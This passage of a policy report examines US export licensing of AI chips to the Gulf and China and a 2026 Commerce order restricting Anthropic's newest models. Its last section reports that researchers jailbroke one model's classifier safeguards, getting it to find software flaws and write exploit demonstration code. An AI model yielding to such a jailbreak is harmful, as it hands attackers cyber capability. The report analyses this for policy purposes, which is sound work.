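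Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented" in the confidence it gave American policymakers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. It is unclear how much of the system exists. In November 2025, G42 said the licensing of its chips built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed together. In February, it announced that it would establish one. By April, the State Department was saying that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, while the Regulated Technology Environment was already in operation (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The company may have used the phrase loosely at first. Because the license terms are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS required the system or G42 volunteered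 it.

G42 also did not specify who would review the data. It mentioned "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live feed to BIS or a meeting twice a year. If BIS sees the data only when it asks, the system is more like a company's internal log than a report.

### A university's license

The fullest public description of a negotiated license in the Gulf concerns the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, whose supercomputer ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. According to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, the license required controls on AI models, screening of end uses and rules for handling data. To meet these conditions, KAUST adapted the procedures it already used for research computing, including an evaluation committee that dated from 2009. The Commerce Department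 also approved an outside security consultant to oversee the installation.

That consultant is Alvarez & Marsal, whose team had helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm. In its white paper, Alvarez & Marsal recommends that the government make outside consultants a regular part of such licenses. The firm discloses all this. Since few others have seen the license, the paper is useful evidence of what BIS asked for, but it is weaker evidence that the controls work.

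### License-free chips for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS exempted a list of recipients in the UAE from needing licenses for AI chips at all. It kept the requirement for everyone else there. Under the rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list, which began with:

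- agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS's exemption for chips set no security standard and did not require the recipient to report. The rule did keep the existing limits on sales to companies headquartered in China. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that an exporter also still needed a license for chips that it knew would train models for such companies for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. These limits did not cover ordinary commercial rentals of computing power. Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) reports critics' concern that G42's computing power could end up leased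 to Beijing. In July 2026, the general rules addressed this concern only in part, and any further protection depended on what G42 had promised privately. BIS's November rule on remote access later narrowed the gap.

The exemption may also have ended the conditions that BIS had imposed on G42 eight months earlier, since conditions generally lapse when a license is no longer needed. If the "rigorous" requirements of November 2025 appeared only in the licenses, G42 could have stopped complying in July without violating the export rules. G42 or the two governments might have made the same promises in another agreement. The State Department had linked the UAE's continued access to "demonstrable security compliance" in April, so the US government probably still expected the controls to stay in place. But BIS could not fine anyone for failing to meet an expectation that was not a license condition.

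BIS kept one strong form of leverage. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise, and the agency said that they would have to apply again if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then. It did not explain whether that means moving their headquarters, incorporating in the United States or selling control to Americans. These changes would have quite different consequences for a company whose controlling shareholder is a foreign security chief.

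Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review ordinary license applications.

BIS justified the change mainly by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the change as a reward. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) added that American technology companies stood to gain revenue. Neither reason has much to do with how well G42 guards its chips. A government that loosens conditions to thank an ally may tighten them again when relations worsen, regardless of how the company has behaved.

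The rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, but Humain kept growing. By the end of August 2026 it had AMD chips running in the kingdom and serving customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer that it did not name publicly (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). BIS may well know who the customer is. At Soliman's ratio, 50 megawatts would give that customer about 25,000 chips.

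### The American AI Exports Program

The administration has also tried to make such deals more routine. In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for sale abroad. In each proposal, the companies have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers and how they will keep the models secure. The Commerce Department took proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026.

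Selected groups receive faster review of their export licenses, priority for federal credit, diplomatic help in foreign markets and coordination among US agencies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. They still need the licenses. The program therefore gives the government a second chance to bargain, before anyone has applied to BIS, and with the AI developer as well as the chip seller. In principle the government could offer a quicker license in exchange for information about the developer's models, but under the order it requests information only about their security.

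The program became less appealing in its last weeks of applications, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the program. A technology industry source said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off and the program was still worth joining, but that companies should plan for part of their package to become unavailable. Foreign buyers have reason to do the same. Unreliable supply also weakens license conditions, because a buyer who expects to lose access anyway gains less by complying.

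### Published and negotiated terms compared

The three main arrangements since 2024 differ in how much an outsider can learn about them:

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | UAE exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Data centers in eligible countries | Two companies | Listed recipients, and others that apply |
| Who decides | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Commerce announced it; other reviewers not named | Commerce Secretary, after consulting two officials |
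| Security terms | Published outline, with details in each approval letter | "Rigorous", unpublished | None stated for chips |
| Reports by the data center | Every six months, on chips, customers and use | Required, contents unpublished | None stated for chips |
| Investment in the US | None | Part of wider agreements with both states | UAE reaffirmed matching investment |

The program with the clearest terms does not appear to have approved anyone. This is a serious argument for bargaining, because conditions have no effect if no company accepts them. G42 and Humain did accept some negotiated conditions, and chips have arrived.

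Negotiated terms can also be tailored to the buyer. A university can check users project by project through a committee of researchers, while a cloud company with thousands of customers needs automated screening. A single set of rules would probably be too strict for the university or too loose for the cloud company. Private terms also spare governments some embarrassment. Countries resented the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it ranked them in public, whereas the UAE could make concessions to Washington in 2025 without making them all public.

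The claim that bargaining is faster is harder to support. G42 waited six months between the framework agreement and its license. Soliman complained of a "regulatory fog" between approval and delivery, a delay that makes chips less valuable because newer ones soon overtake them. Alvarez & Marsal credit the success of KAUST and G42 partly to backing from heads of state and years of preparation, and doubt that the next projects will have either. The fastest route so far is the 30-day decision in the July rule, which BIS published rather than negotiated with individual buyers.

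The government could publish the standard that security measures have to meet and still keep secret the details that would help thieves, such as where the sensors are or how software detects tampering. Soliman wanted it to publish its requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries, so that other buyers would know what to build. In nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly publishes its safeguards agreements with states but keeps the arrangements for individual facilities confidential.

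BIS may have struggled to agree on a public standard. Alvarez & Marsal report that the administration withdrew a draft successor to the AI Diffusion Rule from interagency review in March 2026, reportedly because officials disagreed about who should qualify, how to treat allies and how to enforce the rule. Individual deals let the government proceed without resolving those disputes.

Outsiders cannot check conditions that are negotiated in private. If BIS had quietly dropped a reporting duty to please an ally, Congress and the press might never have found out. The dispute over MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE, shows how publication can help. In one sentence of its July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" chip license applications involving MGX. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), the firm had made a $2 billion investment using a digital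 currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt and demanded that Commerce officials testify. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule showed that these dealings had influenced the Commerce Department. But because the promise was published, critics could challenge it the day the rule appeared, which they could not have done if BIS had made it in a private letter.

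If the United States told a rival state such as China that G42 reports regularly on how its chips are used, China could not judge the value of that statement without knowing what the reports cover and what happens if G42 omits something. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts the terms in confidence, but China would then need some assurance that the terms had not changed since. In the UAE, BIS went from requiring licenses with reports to requiring neither for the same company within eight months.

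### Whether any term concerns how models are developed

Most of the known terms concern equipment, customers and money. G42 promised to phase out Huawei equipment and to track where its chips are and who uses them, and the UAE promised to invest in the United States. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, likewise describes the agreements with both countries as centered on large-scale infrastructure, to be built with Gulf money and American technology.

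The controls on AI models in KAUST's license come closest to an exception. Alvarez & Marsal does not describe them in detail, but its general design for such sites includes permission for each project, approval of individual workloads, protection of trained models and limits on exporting their weights. If KAUST follows that design, someone there has to learn what each research group plans to train before it can start. A government could build a disclosure duty on this, because the information is already in one place and an approved outsider can inspect it. But the controls are meant to keep forbidden users and uses off the machine. There is no public evidence that KAUST has to tell BIS how capable a model turned out to be or whether it passed any safety tests.

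KAUST also does not train the models that a rival would worry about most. In July 2026, four companies that do train leading models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, gained license-free access to chips in the UAE. The companies wanted this access and BIS had the power to refuse it, so BIS could have asked for regular reports on their training runs in return, but it published no such condition.

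## Conditions on chips and computing power sold to a rival's companies

BIS requires more of Chinese companies than of the American developers that received license-free chips in the UAE. This is true when Chinese companies buy chips and, since November 2026, when they rent large amounts of computing power abroad. The disclosure argument is meant to calm China's fears, so China's response to these conditions deserves as much attention as the conditions themselves.

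### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping it just below the limits that BIS set in 2023. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's, but its memory bandwidth is almost as high, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licenses after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips.

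This condition was odd because it had nothing to do with how a buyer used the chips. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15 percent but had not published a rule requiring it. Some of its Chinese customers had received licenses by then, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them.

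On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell more powerful chips to China, the H200 and the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The government collects this fee as a tariff on imports, which avoids the ban on taxing exports. The rule that BIS published in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026), the White House imposed a 25 percent tariff on January 14 on chips defined by the same performance thresholds.

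### What a seller has to show

The January rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow. Newer and much more powerful chips such as the GB300 still face a presumption of denial.

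The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Morgan Lewis reads this as ruling out designs made solely for export, as the H20 was. The limit on volume has the same effect. For each product, the computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the product's launch. If American customers had received 2 million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive 1 million. An export-only chip could not be sent at all, because American customers would have received none.

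To apply the limit, BIS requires the seller to state how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. The seller must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.

The independent American laboratory that tests the chips must have no financial stake in the deal. It measures computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and may test a sample from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

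The remaining requirements concern the buyer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the seller must list any remote users located in, or ultimately owned from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

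If the buyer rents out chips, the seller must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The seller must also verify that they will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.

Read literally, the second of these conditions requires a Chinese company to get Washington's permission before publishing a model it trained on rented H200s, because publication would transfer the weights to thousands of users whom nobody had named to BIS. This could have large consequences, since several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. BIS may have meant only to stop private transfers to the Chinese military, and the wording is loose enough to allow that reading. Even so, this condition goes further into AI development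 than any of the published terms for the Gulf.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned sellers about the cost of gathering this information and the risk of certifying it. An American company has to certify what a Chinese cloud company's customers will do, relying mostly on the cloud company's word. BIS wrote that it would routinely check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

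The general rule does not require the buyer to report anything after delivery. BIS could add that duty to an individual license. Otherwise, it would receive a detailed description of the buyer's plans but no later report on whether the buyer had followed them.

### Beijing's answer

China's government objected to the H20 before any had arrived under the new licenses. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "backdoors" that would let outsiders control it or collect data from it. The regulator pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and cited American experts who thought tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued publicly against adding them.

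In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China.

The H200 met a similar reception. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted David Sacks's view that China was "rejecting" the chip. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let H200s in. Later that month, it reported that the authorities had approved a first batch for a few large companies. In late February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned anything from these approvals and did not know whether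 China would let the chips in.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the ratio used earlier for the Gulf, that is about 750,000 chips. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies have obtained many more chips outside the licensing system than the small quantities Nvidia described in February, and BIS received no customer lists for these unlicensed chips.

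Beijing probably had several motives. It wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and refusing an American product gives it leverage in trade talks. But its worry about tracking was reasonable given what American legislators were proposing, and the H200 rule must have added to it. Every H200 bound for China has to stop in the United States, where it is handled by a laboratory that BIS can dismiss at will. In a press release, BIS (2026) said the testing would verify the chip's "performance and security", although the rule itself covers only performance. Washington regards the laboratory as a safeguard against sellers who understate a chip's power, but a Chinese security official could easily see it as an opportunity to tamper with the chips.

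China's refusal shows that these conditions work only if the buyer wants the chips and its government lets it take them. American negotiators could offer Alibaba or ByteDance more chips in return for more disclosure and still fail if Beijing blocks the purchase.

### Computing power for rent

The January rule left Chinese companies with a reason to use chips in other countries. BIS would review license applications case by case only for H200s sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, BIS would refuse a license by default. The company could still rent chips there, including newer ones that no Chinese buyer could get a license for.

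Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Renting out the computing power was generally legal. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China itself, which would have been illegal even under the older rules.

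Nvidia had begun to restrict this business before BIS did. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in early November that the company wanted its data center customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This was a private condition rather than a license term, but a customer that depends on Nvidia for its next chips would find it hard to ignore.

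BIS then issued its November rule, which requires a license for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data center giving companies from Macau or a D:5 country more than 12 million TPP. A company is considered to be from one of these places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

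That limit, about 760 H200s, equals only 200 of the newer GB300 processors, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. But they could repeat the training run for V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are close to H200s in computing speed.

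BIS is less clear about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries and in another to "an entity". If the limit is per customer, a data center could rent 700 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies without a license, but if it is combined, renting that many to a second company would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address both the threshold and how computing power is added up in their comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

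BIS combines "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate. That would make an operator's duties easier to work out and probably make any later inspection easier.

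The rule also applies after delivery. A data center that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a license if it later starts supplying more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". BIS's main threat against a foreign owner is again to withhold the next shipment.

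Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that the chips must do nothing else and that the exemption has its own reporting requirement. The exemption will probably be hard to police because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and a company could use the chips for recommendations during the day and for training at night. Anyone checking compliance would have to see the workloads or trust the customer's report.

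The rule separately requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for American buyers and their foreign subsidiaries applies only if the exporter submits reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

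### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H200s in a data center in Johor. It rents 500 to an AI developer in Shanghai and 1,500 to a carmaker in Germany. The Shanghai developer has access to 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800), which is below the threshold. The table shows how the result changes under other arrangements.

| What happens | Chinese customer's access | Is a license needed? |
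|---|---:|---|
| Nothing changes | 7.9 million TPP | No |
| The operator imports 1,000 more H200s for the carmaker | 7.9 million | Yes, because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| The developer takes over 400 of the carmaker's chips | 14.2 million | Yes, for the change of use |
| The developer rents 400 more chips already installed at a linked site | 14.2 million | Yes, for the change of use |
| The same, but the two sites are not linked | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | Apparently not |
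| The Chinese customer is an online shop that uses 900 chips only for recommendations | 14.2 million | No, if the operator meets the reporting requirement |

The carmaker's order needs a license even though no Chinese company is involved. But when the developer takes over the carmaker's 400 chips, the chips stay in their racks, and the operator may change only a few settings. BIS would be unlikely to notice unless the operator applied for a license or an inspector read its records.

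If the operator belonged to an American company, it could import the 1,000 chips for the carmaker without a license, as long as the exporter filed its reports. It would still need a license before giving the developer 900 chips, because the limit on Chinese access applies worldwide and has no exemption for American owners.

The operator also has to know who owns its European customer. The robot maker Kuka belongs to the Chinese appliance company Midea. If Kuka, rather than the carmaker, rented the 1,500 chips, it alone would have 23.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a license even though Kuka is based in Germany.

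### The security case

BIS argues that a remote user can do the same harm as an owner. It lists weapons design, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks and disinformation among the possible uses of advanced models. The older rules already stopped a Chinese company from buying chips for its own data center in Malaysia, so it made little sense to let the company use the same chips remotely because a Malaysian firm owned them. BIS presents the new rule as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on shipments.

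This is a strong argument, but much of its strength depends on accepting the original restriction. The same administration had defended selling H200s to China ten months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said then that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had likewise argued that competing abroad would help American companies hold off Chinese rivals.

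The two policies are somewhat inconsistent. In the hypothetical above, the January rule would have allowed BIS to approve the export of 1 million H200s to China, while the November rule requires a license before a foreign data center lets Chinese companies use 761 H200s. One could defend the difference by pointing out that data centers abroad have better chips than China can buy, and that an H200 application lists the users, whereas BIS previously received no information about rentals. Both points are fair, but they are better reasons to require a license for rentals than to set the limit so low.

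The awkwardness may reflect a dispute within the government. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented, and inferred from it that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained publicly that Commerce stood in the way of action on Megaspeed and chip exports, according to TechSpot.

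### Objections from industry, host countries and China

Cloud companies stand to lose a lot of business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. One foreign cloud provider had already said Nvidia's 51 percent requirement would "definitely hurt business", according to Udinmwen. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients under the new rule could expose them to lawsuits.

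Operators also have a complaint about fairness, because some of them bought chips and signed contracts relying on BIS's long-standing view that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator that followed the published advice may now have to break a contract with a Chinese customer or lose its supply of chips.

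Host governments were more guarded. Singapore said it was discussing the rule with Washington and looking for ways to give its companies "trusted access" to chips. Malaysia noted that it had required permits since July 2025 to export or transship American AI chips. Both have reason to cooperate, since BIS said it would consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

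Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, expects companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to avoid choosing between the United States and China. EconoTimes reads the text as milder, because the text sets tests for particular shipments and uses. In the Malaysian example, the operator can legally keep its Chinese customer at 500 chips indefinitely, but it may still drop the customer because of Nvidia's revenue requirement or a bank's concerns.

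China objected in 2025 mainly because a chip that can report its location or shut down on command gives the United States power over whoever depends on it. The November rule does not require such features, but it supports the wider complaint about American control because it showed that Washington could also restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in third countries. A Chinese company that had moved its training to Malaysia in compliance with American rules found that the rules had changed. This strengthens Beijing's case for relying on Chinese chips, even for companies that would prefer Nvidia's.

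### What Washington learns

BIS would learn from an application to sell H200s who was buying the chips, how the buyer protected them, who would use them remotely and how many Nvidia had sold in the United States. If BIS asked how a Chinese cloud company planned to track model weights, it might also learn something about which models the company's customers were training.

Under the November rule, a data center that applies for a license has to identify its large Chinese customers, and BIS can make regular reports a condition of approval. The exporters' reports on chips for American companies should show how much computing power those companies are building in the five countries. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. BIS says this will give it "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced production in other countries.

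BIS will learn least about the companies that stop needing a license. A Chinese developer can rent less computing power than the threshold, use Chinese chips or buy smuggled ones. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to train their models in China and use foreign data centers only to run them. If that happens, the rule will have moved training, which Washington most wants to understand, to China, where it is hardest to observe. The rule may also have made training slower and more expensive, which was its main purpose.

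### Whether such conditions can build confidence

The conditions could reassure Washington somewhat if they produced reliable reports that most licensed H200s in China were being used to answer shoppers' questions. But a Chinese cloud company that admits to renting chips to a military laboratory loses its chips, so it has a reason to conceal the customer. Companies would be more likely to report honestly if they weren't penalized for such admissions, though BIS could hardly promise that while using the same reports to decide who may have chips.

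It is harder to see how the conditions reassure Beijing. They require Chinese companies and their suppliers to inform the United States, which tells China nothing in return. BIS also states that the November restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Under the Helsinki Final Act, by contrast, states announced troop movements that both sides feared, and the announcements weakened neither army. A Chinese official reading the November rule would learn that the United States wanted to hold back Chinese AI and was prepared to press Malaysia and Singapore to help.

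Licensed trade arguably still has a calming effect even when its purpose is hostile. A published limit is easier to plan around than a secret one. Washington has less reason to fear that China will suddenly leap ahead if Chinese companies depend on American chips, and American companies that depend on Chinese customers have a reason to lobby for calm. China could also learn a little about the United States from the limit on H200 volume. If Chinese companies received 300,000 H200s under it, Beijing would know that American customers had bought at least 600,000.

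All of this requires the terms to stay stable for a while. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then offered the much more powerful H200 on different terms. Ten months later it restricted the rentals that had been legal throughout that period. China's policy on which chips companies could buy was no steadier, and neither government had much chance to learn whether the other would keep to an arrangement.

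Beijing would probably be most interested in the November rule's reports about American companies. They could show how many advanced chips Microsoft or Google was sending to Malaysia each month, which China cannot easily check for itself. However, BIS wants the reports to catch diversion, so it has no need to ask which models the companies will train there.

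## Export licensing applied to an AI developer's own models

BIS learns little from the rules on chips and rented computing power about the models that American companies are developing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to the models themselves by ordering Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner used its two newest models. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after the company made promises about security, future releases and reports to the government. This is the only known case of a government using export controls to obtain promises from a leading developer about its own models.

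### The models and the jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

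Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next. David Sacks, giving the government's version, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawfare adds that, according to an official, the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release and Anthropic had declined.

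Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It believed the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

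Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check some of its results. The government published no evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Anthropic did not mention the demonstration code in its first statement. Officials also had to decide quickly whether the jailbreak could unlock more of the ability that Fable shared with Mythos, which a few minor results could not rule out.

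Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers considered the original safeguards strong, although their weakness was supposedly the reason for the order.

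Some people suspected a political motive for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that label illegal and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned a different department and law. Two weeks after the order, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company.

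### Why a ban on foreign users became a shutdown

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. BIS uses this kind of letter, called an is-informed letter, to impose a license requirement on a single company immediately. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to have a license "until further notice" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

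Anthropic needed no license to serve Americans, and Lutnick explained how it could apply for one to serve everyone else, so the requirement was not formally a ban. But it took effect immediately, and the normal licensing process can take 90 days. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic also had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, so blocking foreign addresses would have missed a French student in Boston. The company therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

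An exporter of AI chips has a limited number of buyers and can ask each one who owns it. Anthropic, by contrast, said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. A chip company could have followed the order by holding back some shipments, but the order left Anthropic with no practical way to keep serving even the customers it was allowed to serve.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model.

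### The letters of June 26 and June 30

From the start, the administration presented the order as one Anthropic could end by fixing the problem. Sacks wrote that officials hoped the company would do so and that Fable could then return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

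Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, partly lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

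The model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government could approve each organization on a short list, which it could not do for Fable's users. Lutnick also exempted the organizations' foreign staff, so Anthropic did not have to check, for example, the citizenship of every engineer at a power company.

The third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

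- proactively detect and address security risks
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

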